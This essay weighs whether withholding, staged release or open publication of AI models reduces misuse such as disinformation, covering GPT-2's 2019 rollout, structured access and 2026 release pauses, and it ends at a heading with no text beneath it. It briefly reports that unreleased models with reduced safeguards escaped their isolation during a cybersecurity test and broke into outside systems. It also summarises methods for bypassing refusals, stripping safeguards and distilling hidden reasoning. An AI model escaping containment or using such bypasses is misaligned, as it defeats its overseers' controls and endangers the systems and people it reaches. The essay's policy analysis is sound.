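# Do secrecy and small size make AI research safer to release? Release decisions, model scale and misuse

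## What can be released, what can be hidden, and what model size means

Every organisation that builds an AI model has to decide how much of it to share. Sharing helps other researchers and businesses, but it may also help people who want to do harm. With text generators, a long-standing worry is large-scale disinformation. Developers tend to respond either that attackers cannot get the work or will not notice it, or that the model is too small to matter. Both responses depend on words such as "released", "hidden" and "small", each of which has several meanings.

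Suppose a university group has trained a model to write news-style text. The group has a draft paper, the training code, the dataset and the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. It also has a fine-tuned variant, a copy trained further on opinion columns to argue better. The group could publish any of these research artefacts, or keep them all and let people send requests to a copy of the model on its own servers.

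| Artefact | What a stranger can do with it | What the group still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | Learn the method and try to rebuild the model | The model itself, but no rebuilt version |
| Code | Repeat the training with less guesswork, or point it at other text | The model itself, but no rebuilt version |
| Dataset | Train or fine-tune other models on it | The model itself, but no model trained on the data |
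| Weights | Run the model in private, copy it, alter it, strip out its safeguards, pass it on | Only its own copy |
| Fine-tuned variant | Use the specialised skill at once, without the data or labour behind it | Only its own copy |
| Hosted access | Send requests and read the outputs | Filters, usage logs, user accounts and the off switch |

A paper and code help only someone who also has data, computing power and skill. Someone who downloads a model's weights needs much less, and many people do alter them. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre and colleagues (2025) traced downloads on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models. Models fine-tuned from earlier ones accounted for 21% of downloads, and models given further general training accounted for another 16%.

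### From fully closed to fully open

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, described six levels of release, from fully closed to fully open. A fully closed system stays within the developer's organization, and outsiders may not know it exists. In a staged release, the developer releases successively larger or more capable versions and checks for misuse between them, as OpenAI did with its text generator GPT-2 in 2019. Hosted access lets people use the model through a web page or chat window. Access through an application programming interface (API) lets other people's software send requests to the model, and some developers also allow fine-tuning this way. In a downloadable release, the developer provides the weights but withholds something else, often the training data. A fully open release includes everything.

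Staged release fits awkwardly on this line because it is a timetable, while the other five levels are degrees of access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, omits it from its list of sharing options and instead distinguishes APIs that allow fine-tuning from those that do not. Developers can also limit access to approved users at any level short of fully open. Policy writers call it structured access when people use a model through a controlled interface and never receive the weights.

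Making the weights public is the largest step in the range of release options. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes open-weight models as having "no undo button". Before that step, according to Zhang (2026) in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy*, a developer can update the safety filters, monitor use, revoke access or shut the system down. None of this works on a copy on someone else's computer. A platform can delete the download page, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as a real barrier to casual misuse, but a determined person can look for a copy stored or posted elsewhere.

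Waiting has value because a developer can publish withheld weights later but cannot take back published ones if a new misuse comes to light. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent staged release by Z.AI, the Chinese company that co-wrote the framework. Z.AI first gave its GLM-5.3 model to vetted security partners, then widened access and opened an API, and published the weights last. Withheld weights can leak, however. Stability AI began in 2022 by hosting its image generator Stable Diffusion, and by Solaiman's account the weights leaked 12 days later.

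### Three kinds of obscurity

Obscurity is protection that depends on attackers not having an artefact or not noticing it. The artefact may be unpublished, restricted to approved users, or public but little known. How well each of these protects depends on the attacker. Tse and colleagues sort the people who might exploit a powerful open-weight model into four tiers: ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools, skilled developers who can fine-tune a model on a single machine, professional teams that can re-engineer one, and well-resourced actors whose money and expertise match those of a model developer.

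Keeping a model unpublished shuts out ordinary users and skilled developers, unless something equally good is available elsewhere. It does less to stop the top tier, whose members can build their own model or try to steal the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but warned that security at some companies may not withstand sophisticated attackers. Secrecy also becomes less effective once the developer describes the work. OpenAI's report on GPT-2, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), conceded that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy after the company had described the model and released a smaller version, because motivated people could replicate the rest.

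Restricting access to approved users mainly keeps out people who cannot pass the check or do not want to give their name. Anthropic restricted its Mythos model this way because of the model's hacking ability. When the developer hosts the model, it can monitor approved users and remove them, although users can share passwords and an abusive request may look like an ordinary one. Sharing the weights only with approved users is less reliable, because the restriction holds only as long as every recipient keeps the file private. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) cites Meta's first LLaMA model, from March 2023, as proof of how hard such limits are to enforce.

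Most public models attract little attention. *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, 2026) reported in March that about half of the models on the platform had fewer than 200 downloads each, while the top 200 models accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. Hugging Face's summer report, as covered by 华尔街见闻 in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), put the share with fewer than 200 lifetime downloads at 85.6% of 2.96 million models. New uploads cannot explain such a large jump in a few months, so the two reports probably counted differently.

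Obscurity stops only people who do not search. Download counts are a bad guide to ability, because a fine-tuned variant with forty downloads may keep nearly all the skill of the famous model it is based on. Not every attacker has to find or modify the model personally, either. Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. Little-known weights therefore stay harmless only as long as no capable person both finds them and wants to share them.

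### Parameters, training compute and running hardware

People who call a model small usually mean it has few parameters, the individual numbers in its weights. They may also mean it took little computation to train, or that it runs on cheap hardware. A model that is small by one of these measures is often small by the others, but not always.

The parameter count largely fixes how much memory a model needs. Multiply the number of parameters by the bytes that each one occupies, then add roughly 20% for working space:

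memory in gigabytes ≈ billions of parameters × bytes per parameter × 1.2

In *Beyond Release* (2025), Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues examined the hardware needed to run Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters. At the original two bytes per parameter, the weights alone fill 810 gigabytes and need at least 11 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, which cost about $25,000 each. By the same formula, a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 65 gigabytes. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, it needs about 16, which fits on a good consumer graphics card. A sensible upper limit for a "small" model is therefore 30 billion parameters. Models near this size attract a lot of interest. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026, gained popularity faster than any earlier model on Hugging Face, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026).

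Training compute, the measure behind some legal thresholds, depends on the amount of training text as well as on the parameter count. A common rule of thumb is

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

where a token is a word or a piece of one. A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. One with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 5.9 × 10²³. The "small" model cost more to train. Whoever downloads it pays none of that. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that Meta's Llama 2 series would have cost around $6 million to train at early-2024 cloud prices, and a stranger with the weights starts from the finished product.

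Compression widens the gap between what a developer spends to build a model and what a user needs to run it. Quantisation stores each parameter in fewer bits, pruning removes some parameters, and distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Each method can reduce performance, but the savings can be large. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues priced the chips for running DeepSeek's v3 model at $256,000 or more, while an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from the related R1 model runs on a personal computer.

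Post-training, the training that follows the main run, changes a model's abilities without requiring a larger model. Someone who wants one narrow skill can fine-tune a modest model for it, and methods that need little computing power adjust only a small set of added numbers and leave the original weights unchanged. Hugging Face observes that such adaptation often quickly narrows the gap between small systems and the best ones. Users can also use more computation at run time, without changing the parameter count, by letting a model reason at length before it answers or by asking for twenty drafts and keeping the best. Repeated calls to a weaker model sometimes match a stronger one, although Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues note that the approach has limits.

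Hardware is less of a barrier than its purchase price suggests, because people can rent it or pay a hosting company by the token. 凤凰网 lists Z.AI's GLM-5.2 at $4.40 per million tokens of output, so a thousand-word article would cost well under one US cent. The model's developer does not normally see requests sent to an independent host.

华尔街见闻 reports that models under one billion parameters account for 83% of downloads of models whose size is known, and models above 100 billion for 1%. Many of the small models are used for search, tagging and document processing, so the figures are weak evidence of which models a propagandist would choose.

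### The stages of an influence operation

An influence operation is an organised and usually covert effort to shift public opinion, often through false accounts or news outlets. Suppose a client pays a contractor to turn voters in a neighbouring country against a trade agreement. The contractor first plans which voters to target, which grievances to use and which languages to write in, then produces content such as posts, articles, images and replies. Somebody must also set up and run the accounts or websites that carry this content, give them plausible histories and keep them from being shut down. Distribution is the separate job of getting the content in front of people, through advertising, recommendation algorithms, sympathetic influencers or repetition. Finally, the audience may ignore the content, believe it, share it or act on it.

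A text generator most obviously helps propagandists produce content, but Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, expected wider effects. Cheaper text could draw in more propagandists, and fluent text could help those who know little of the target's language or culture. Investigators often catch campaigns because many accounts paste the same message, and a model can word each one differently. A model can also hold one-to-one conversations, which blurs the line between producing content and distributing it.

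Goldstein and colleagues also named four requirements for such an operation, each a point where someone could interrupt it: a capable model has to exist, the propagandists need reliable access to it, they need the means to spread its output, and the output has to affect its audience. Release decisions affect who has access to a model and, through published methods and code, who can build a capable one. Social media platforms, governments and the audience itself mostly control the other two requirements.

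### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of releasing a model is the harm that the release adds beyond what attackers could already do with existing tools. A model may be useful to an attacker but add no marginal risk, if the attacker already had something as good. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of an open model that supplies biological information anyone can read on Wikipedia. Releasing it adds no new risk, even though the subject sounds alarming.

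"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" proposes estimating marginal risk by naming the threat, describing existing risks and defences, and then looking for evidence of added harm. Analysts should also consider how easily defenders could adapt, and state their assumptions. Of the seven earlier misuse studies the paper checked against this list, six had incomplete analyses.

The result depends heavily on the comparison. The university group's text generator may add no risk if free models of equal quality already exist, but rather more if propagandists would otherwise have to use a monitored service. Each release also changes the comparison, because the new model becomes one of the existing tools against which people judge the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases can compound in this way. If ten releases each raise the risk by 3%, together they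 raise it by about 34%, and a reviewer who compared each model only with the one before it could have approved all ten.

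## The view that withholding and staged release reduce misuse

Supporters of withholding argue that delaying a model's release, or never giving its weights to anyone outside the company, leaves fewer people able to misuse it and gives everyone else time to prepare. They rarely expect a model to stay secret for good. OpenAI tried withholding GPT-2 in 2019, and in November 2026 AI companies were giving similar reasons for holding back much stronger models.

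### The case for holding back

A developer cannot recall published weights, so a mistaken release is permanent, while a mistaken delay costs only time. A rough inequality captures the argument. Let p be the chance that the extra months reveal a misuse serious enough to change the decision, H the harm that staying closed would then prevent, b the benefit that the public loses for each month of waiting, and t the number of months. Waiting pays when

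p × H > b × t

With p at 5%, H at 1,000 units, b at 5 and t at 6, the left side is 50 and the right side is 30, so the developer should wait. If there is an even chance that somebody else will publish an equally good model anyway, the expected harm prevented falls to 25, and the developer should publish. Much of the disagreement about withholding is about how likely somebody else is to publish such a model.

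Even if a rival model is certain to arrive, defenders may use the time before it does. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window" in cybersecurity, a brief period in which defenders can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have equally good tools. This reasoning fits disinformation less well, because disinformation has no equivalent of a software patch that stops every later attacker who tries the same flaw. Extra months help against disinformation only if platforms get better at finding fake accounts, researchers learn what persuades people, or readers grow warier. Solaiman notes that substantial research on a model's social effects takes at least several weeks and sometimes years.

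A developer that hosts its model can also watch for misuse and ban the people responsible. In September 2026 Anthropic published a report on people who had used its Claude models for purposes including weapons development, surveillance and fraud, according to Anderson Morris, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI companies to slow down development*. Hosting did not stop these people from trying, but if they had run downloaded weights on their own machines, Anthropic would have had no logs to examine.

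Finally, most people who would like to misuse a model cannot build one. Rebuilding a model takes data, computing power and engineering skill, and each requirement excludes some people. OpenAI relied on this reasoning in 2019. It knew that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2, but expected its release strategy to limit how many organisations could do so at first.

### GPT-2, February to November 2019

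OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. It could stay coherent for a page or more, though it sometimes repeated itself or described fires burning under water. About half of its attempts were reasonable on familiar subjects such as Brexit, but it often did badly on technical ones.

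OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the malicious uses that worried the company: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam and phishing. OpenAI also warned that synthetic text, images, audio and video were together making disinformation campaigns cheaper. It therefore withheld the dataset, the training code and the full model's weights, but published a technical paper, code for generating text, and a model less than a tenth the size of the full one. The company called the decision an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong.

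In May OpenAI turned the experiment into a programme of publishing larger versions in stages and giving selected partners early access to the ones it was still withholding.

| Month in 2019 | Size of the newly public model | What OpenAI did alongside |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Published the paper and the code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Published samples of output from all four sizes, and shared the two largest models with partners |
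| August | 774 million | Published a report on the first six months and a model contract for sharing weights |
| November | 1.5 billion | Published a detector for the full model's text |

OpenAI first reported the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters and later corrected the counts. Before the May release, it considered how easily people could generate coherent text with each size, how soon others might publish something similar, and how much demand there was for good uses. It concluded that many groups could already train a model about as capable as the 355-million-parameter version.

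Four research organisations studied the larger models. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain tested whether readers believed GPT-2's articles. In one group, 72% found them credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected the GPT-2 samples, to imitate a propagandist discarding the bad ones. A later Cornell survey compared the sizes and gave the 355-million model a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI explained in November that the small increase between the last two made it more willing to publish the full model.

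The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and showed that the model could produce propaganda for each ideology. The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still recognise GPT-2's writing after someone had fine-tuned the model.

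OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, short of the 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy that the company had estimated in August a working system would need. When machine-written posts are rare, even a small error rate produces many false alarms. Suppose a platform checks a million posts, of which a machine wrote 1%, and its detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds. The detector catches 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts, but it also flags 49,500 posts by people, which make up more than four in five of all flagged posts.

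OpenAI also looked for misuse directly. By November it had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code or instructions for doing so and no actual cases. Solaiman and colleagues describe a search of public forums, where amateurs talk openly but professional propagandists mostly do not. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. It then published the full model, partly to give other developers an example of a complete staged release.

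### The copies and what they cost

By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had published a full-size copy. Other developers also held back their larger models. AI21 Labs, a start-up, published only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator, and the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI withheld the larger versions of Grover, a model for writing and detecting fake news. OpenAI took this as a sign that developers could coordinate, though with difficulty.

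Copying GPT-2's design did not guarantee an equally good model. Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich, trained a full-size copy in about a week on Google's cloud hardware and described the work in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*. Leahy planned to publish the weights but decided against it after discussions with OpenAI and others. In a later *Addendum*, Leahy reported that the copy matched the original in most technical details but performed significantly worse.

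In August, two recent master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, trained their own 1.5-billion-parameter model with two colleagues and put the weights online, so withholding GPT-2 no longer kept a model of that size from the public. They pointed out in *OpenGPT-2* that OpenAI's strategy relied on such models being hard to replicate. Neither student had a background in language modelling, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a newsletter article that nonetheless defended staged release. *OpenAI's Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2*, in Analytics India Magazine, reported that the pair wanted to show that the work did not require an elite laboratory "rich in dollars and PhDs". Press coverage at the time valued the cloud computing they used at around $50,000.

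AVID, a public database of AI vulnerabilities, treats the Brown project as proof that a bad actor with enough skill and computing power could have done the same. Many people lack both. A government can easily find $50,000 and two capable engineers, but someone asking about spam on a forum probably cannot. Withholding worked as a barrier for about six months, until one capable group with no bad intentions put the Brown weights online and nobody needed the money or the engineers any longer.

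The cost of reaching a fixed level of ability also falls quickly. Willison (2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who put the original training cost of GPT-2 at about $43,000 and reached a slightly higher benchmark score in January 2026 for about $73, in three hours on a single eight-chip machine. The price had fallen about 2.5 times a year:

cost after n years ≈ $43,000 ÷ 2.5ⁿ

After three years the formula gives about $2,750, which an individual could afford. If a developer withholds a model and then stops improving it, the model therefore becomes easier to copy every year.

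### Why nobody saw misuse

OpenAI found no misuse. This could be because the delay worked, because the model was of little use to propagandists, or because propagandists used it and nobody noticed.

From August, anyone could download the Brown release, a full-size model, yet in November OpenAI still had no strong evidence of misuse. If the missing weights had been the main obstacle, some sign of misuse might have appeared by then. This is a weak test, because the period was short, a campaign takes time to organise, and some propagandists may not have known that the copy existed.

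The Cornell scores suggest that withholding the last version made little difference to propagandists. The 774-million-parameter model, released in August, scored less than 0.2 points lower for credibility on a 10-point scale. Readers believed much of GPT-2's text, so poor writing alone does not explain why propagandists would ignore it. Someone still had to generate several drafts, read them and throw out the failures. For a contractor with cheap writers, GPT-2 may have saved too little work to be worthwhile.

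Seeing no misuse is weaker evidence that none occurred when monitoring is poor. Let d be the chance that monitors would have noticed a campaign that used GPT-2. Seeing nothing multiplies the odds that such a campaign existed by 1 − d. If an analyst began with a 20% belief that one existed, seeing nothing would lower that belief to about 2% with d at 90%, but only to about 18% with d at 10%. OpenAI's ability to detect skilled groups in 2019 was closer to the second case, since it could not see how people used downloaded weights and relied largely on public discussion.

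GPT-2 is therefore poor evidence that staged release prevents misuse, though it is better evidence that a company can carry out a staged release. OpenAI kept to its plan for nine months, gave outsiders time to study the model, and persuaded some other developers to follow. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that the company was creating one. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, praised the intention but doubted that the model deserved "all the fanfare".

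### Structured access and gated downloads

Staged release usually ends with the developer publishing the weights. In *Structured Access*, Toby Shevlane (2022) proposed that developers instead keep the weights and offer controlled, arm's-length use of the model. The developer must then restrict what people can do with the model and stop them from removing the restrictions by altering or reverse-engineering it. Shevlane favoured cloud services because software on a user's own computer is hard to protect in this way. The proposal changed the question for developers from which information to publish, the focus of earlier debates, to which uses to allow.

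In a typical hosted service, a user registers an account and sends a request. A filter may block the request before it reaches the model, and another may check the answer. The service keeps a log, which lets investigators link accounts with similar activity and close them all at once. The developer can also cap the number of requests, refuse fine-tuning, or reserve risky functions for approved customers.

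The developer loses this control once the text leaves the service. A request for ten opinion columns against a trade agreement looks much the same from a campaign group as from a covert propagandist, and a banned user can return under another name. Users can also train a second model, without the safeguards, on the first one's answers. OpenAI has made it harder to extract its models' hidden reasoning for this purpose, though attackers can still collect the ordinary answers. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that attempts to extract the reasoning succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with newer safeguards.

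Gated downloads suit researchers who need a model's weights, for example to study how the model works internally or how fine-tuning changes it. An applicant typically gives a name and institution, describes the project and accepts a licence. The developer can reject the application, but after the download it can enforce the licence only by suing over a breach or refusing to share the next model.

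The risk grows with the number of recipients. If each has an independent 1% chance of leaking the file, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

for n recipients. That comes to about 4% for four recipients, the number of organisations in OpenAI's GPT-2 partnership, and about 63% for a hundred. Meta's LLaMA weights leaked in 2023 under a programme of this kind. Gated access can therefore protect a small study with known partners, but a developer who approves applicants by the hundred should expect the weights to become public.

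### Release pauses and reviews in 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had paused the general release of new frontier (most advanced) models. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reported that the pause covers some of these models and will last until Anthropic's systems for detecting and preventing misuse reach a higher standard. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that the company had continued to update existing models in the preceding months, including the restricted Mythos model.

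Amodei also announced that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, mainly to protect the weights from theft and improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human intentions and values. Some coverage confused this delay with the release pause. The headline of *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) refers to a release, but most of the article is about the training delay. Only the release pause depends on how well Anthropic can stop outsiders from misusing a model. The training delay helps prevent misuse indirectly, because a thief with the weights could bypass every filter.

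Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of AI's risks depends on developers' choices, including the safeguards they build and how they test them. On this view, a release should wait for adequate filters, however long they take. In the GPT-2 programme, by contrast, OpenAI published weights that no filter could protect afterwards.

The argument that release is irreversible is also weaker for a hosted model than for published weights. If Anthropic finds a problem with a model it offers through its own service, it can withdraw the model the same day. It cannot undo harm already done or retrieve answers that someone has used to train a copy, and those risks still justify some caution.

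OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a model has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before it goes to outside customers. During research, the company keeps models in isolated computing environments. For internal use, it tests their alignment and monitors them closely, and for public use it adds protection against large-scale misuse. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short in alignment tests, so that decision is not evidence about misuse by outsiders.

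The quality of such a review depends on the evidence behind it. OpenAI wants developers to prepare safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes them as an aspiration but says the same rigour is hard to achieve for AI, because each new level of ability can bring unexpected behaviour.

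*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources to describe a debate at both companies over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some employees favor this, and outsiders might then use some of the models' abilities through narrower products for business, science or mathematics. Other insiders want the companies to stop training new models.

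Anthropic told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and an incident at OpenAI supports the point. During a cybersecurity test, unreleased models with reduced safeguards got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face and in OpenAI's own research network. Secrecy offers no protection against danger from a model's own behaviour. It is more relevant to disinformation, where the usual fear is misuse by outsiders, because they cannot send requests to a model that only staff can use.

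### Concentrated power and unverifiable claims

Withholding lets the companies that built the strongest models use them for their own research and products while everyone else waits. An Anthropic mathematician, for example, used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. If they did, the gap between the companies and everyone else would widen with every new model. The Tennessee Holler, a news outlet, asked why firms should keep power and funding for models too dangerous to release, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. A company with a uniquely persuasive private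 model could also use it to spread propaganda to the public, or a government could demand access to it.

Supporters of withholding can reply that publishing the weights would give the same power to every propagandist, and that outside control of the companies is a better remedy. Amodei wants regulators to be able to halt the training or deployment of a model that fails safety requirements. Earlier, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose who receives early access, so that testers could publish unflattering results without fear that the developer would exclude them next time. These measures would limit a company's discretion but would not give the public the benefits of a withheld model. The strength of the reply also depends on what oversight exists, and Amodei's proposals are not yet law.

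Another objection is that outsiders cannot check a company's claim that its model is too dangerous to publish. The claim also makes the product look impressive. Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the November announcement. But one day's trading is weak evidence of motive, and delay is a real disadvantage. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Both facts are compatible with a sincere decision that also pleased investors.

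The companies' main answer is to give independent evaluators inside access. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that, depending on the assessment, the evaluators could receive unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and could talk to the engineers responsible. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports.

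The agreements limit what the public will learn. Under Apollo's terms, as described in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz also doubts that required risk reports would constrain a company determined to game them.

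An evaluator with full access to OpenAI could establish whether a model behaves deceptively or whether a filter works as the company describes, but that access alone would not settle whether withholding a model reduced disinformation. That depends on what propagandists would have done with the model and what they used instead, and most of the evidence for this is outside the company.

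## The view that open publication reduces misuse

Supporters of open publication agree that a published model helps some attackers, but they think it helps defenders more. A government that wants a propaganda tool can train or steal one, but universities, election monitors and small social networks usually cannot, so secrecy most hinders people who could study disinformation or defend against it. The argument is based largely on computer security, where long experience supports disclosure, and its strength depends heavily on whether that experience also applies to disinformation.

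### What outsiders can do with public weights

Outsiders with a model's weights can find weaknesses they would miss through hosted access. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* gives an example from research on refusals, the responses in which a model declines harmful requests because it was trained to. Researchers with open weights found that an optimised string of text can get past a refusal, that removing a single direction in a model's internal activity switches refusals off, and that refusal training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. Both closed developers and their attackers can learn from this work. Kapoor and colleagues list a study in which attacks developed on open models also worked on closed ones.

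Researchers also need models that stay the same. Closed developers regularly retire old versions, and nobody can then repeat the experiments that used them. Safety filters on closed models can also block legitimate studies. For example, a team simulating human behaviour may need a model that will write toxic comments.

Defenders can run a downloaded model on their own machines, so a newspaper could use one to search leaked messages from a propaganda contractor without sending them to another company. Defenders can also adapt the model. For example, OpenAI fine-tuned its open-weight gpt-oss models into classifiers that check content against a written policy, and a small platform could use one to enforce its own rules.

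Open weights also spread power, because anyone who has them can decide what the model may generate, rather than the developer alone. Competitors can also build on the work. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that Thinking Machines used data from existing open models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, in the final training phase of Inkling, the open-weight model it released in July. However, Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open models will make the market for chips less concentrated, and propagandists can also decide what a downloaded model may generate.

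Weights reveal less than supporters sometimes suggest, because they do not show what text the developer trained on or how people use the model afterwards. Willison (2026) remarked in *Inkling* that the documentation for Thinking Machines' model was much shorter than usual for an American laboratory and contained almost nothing of interest about the training data. An outsider could test Inkling for political bias but would struggle to trace any bias to its source.

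### A cipher rule from 1883

Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch professor of German in Paris, published six rules for military ciphers in 1883. The telegraph had greatly increased the number of messages that armies needed to protect, and enemies could capture codebooks on the battlefield. His second rule was that a cipher must not depend on secrecy and must cause no trouble if the enemy obtains it, so only the key has to stay secret. The mathematician Claude Shannon later restated this as "the enemy knows the system".

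An army can replace a lost cipher key the same day, but if it relies on a secret design, it has to replace every machine once the design leaks. Security engineers have since applied this reasoning well beyond ciphers. They usually want a system to stay safe even when its design is known, partly because outsiders who can read the design find mistakes its makers missed.

By a related custom, a researcher who finds a software flaw tells the vendor privately, the vendor writes a patch, and the researcher then publishes the details. OpenAI borrowed this language in 2019 when it called GPT-2's staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure". Its critics also drew on software security, according to *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020). Aaron Gokaslan, who helped build the Brown University copy of GPT-2, told Shevlane and Dafoe that software researchers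 often wait only about a month before publishing. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI's delay because he thought such models were not dangerous. When Salesforce published its own model, he accepted that there were dangers and argued that researchers therefore needed access.

Kerckhoffs's rule is about the defender's equipment, so it does not settle the matter. A cipher stays safe after publication because its key is still secret. A text generator is a tool that an attacker might use, and once its weights are public there is no key left to change. The rule applies better to defences, such as a platform's method of finding fake accounts, which should still work when propagandists know how it works. It also suggests that platforms should not count on good text generators staying scarce, but neither point shows that publishing one is harmless.

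### Who gains more from disclosure

Shevlane and Dafoe set out the conditions under which publishing a piece of research helps attackers more than defenders. They first consider whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves, learning it from one another, or waiting for another research group to publish it. Shevlane and Dafoe don't count the last possibility, which researchers often use to excuse publication. They want researchers to ask instead "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?", because otherwise ten groups could each publish on the grounds that the other nine might.

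Some state propaganda agencies could probably do the research themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging only by these agencies, since many other wrongdoers have less talent and computing power. They also distinguish between rebuilding a model from a paper, which many groups can do, and coming up with the paper's ideas, which may be a rare ability.

Attackers must also notice the research, understand it and have whatever else they need to apply it. The people who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Who falls in this zone depends on what researchers publish. A new idea helps strong groups that had not quite reached it, code helps weaker ones, and weights help anyone who cannot pay for training. The contractor hired to turn voters against a trade agreement, with two good programmers and no training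 budget, would benefit most from weights. Secrecy therefore hinders both attackers and defenders who have little money.

Publication can help defenders by alerting them to a misuse or giving them an idea for a fix, and the benefit depends on how many people then work on a fix. An alert adds little when the misuse is already obvious. Large platforms employ many AI researchers and could often make the same discovery themselves, so publication mainly helps smaller defenders.

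After publication, someone has to find a fix that works. Programmers can often patch a software flaw completely within weeks, but fixes can be harder to find in other fields. Scientists still had no HIV vaccine when Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their paper, and a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build better bunkers against nuclear attack.

Finally, the fix has to reach the people who need it. This is harder for locks than for software, which can update itself overnight. In 2003 a computer-security researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to replace each building's whole lock system, and locksmiths accused the researcher of irresponsibility.

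Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse often resembles the locks more than the software, because it exploits ordinary social habits. They cite criminals who used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which is too useful to give up. Readers likewise rely on plausible writing from apparently ordinary people, and teaching them to distrust it might also make them distrust accurate reporting.

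They tentatively conclude that publication will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases. Their argument relies on comparisons between fields, with no direct measurement. It also leaves out the scientific and economic benefits of openness, so it doesn't settle whether publication is good overall. It may also understate the available fixes for disinformation. A platform that learns to recognise a network of false accounts can remove it for all its users at once, even though human credulity can't be fixed.

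### Grover and the case for publishing a generator

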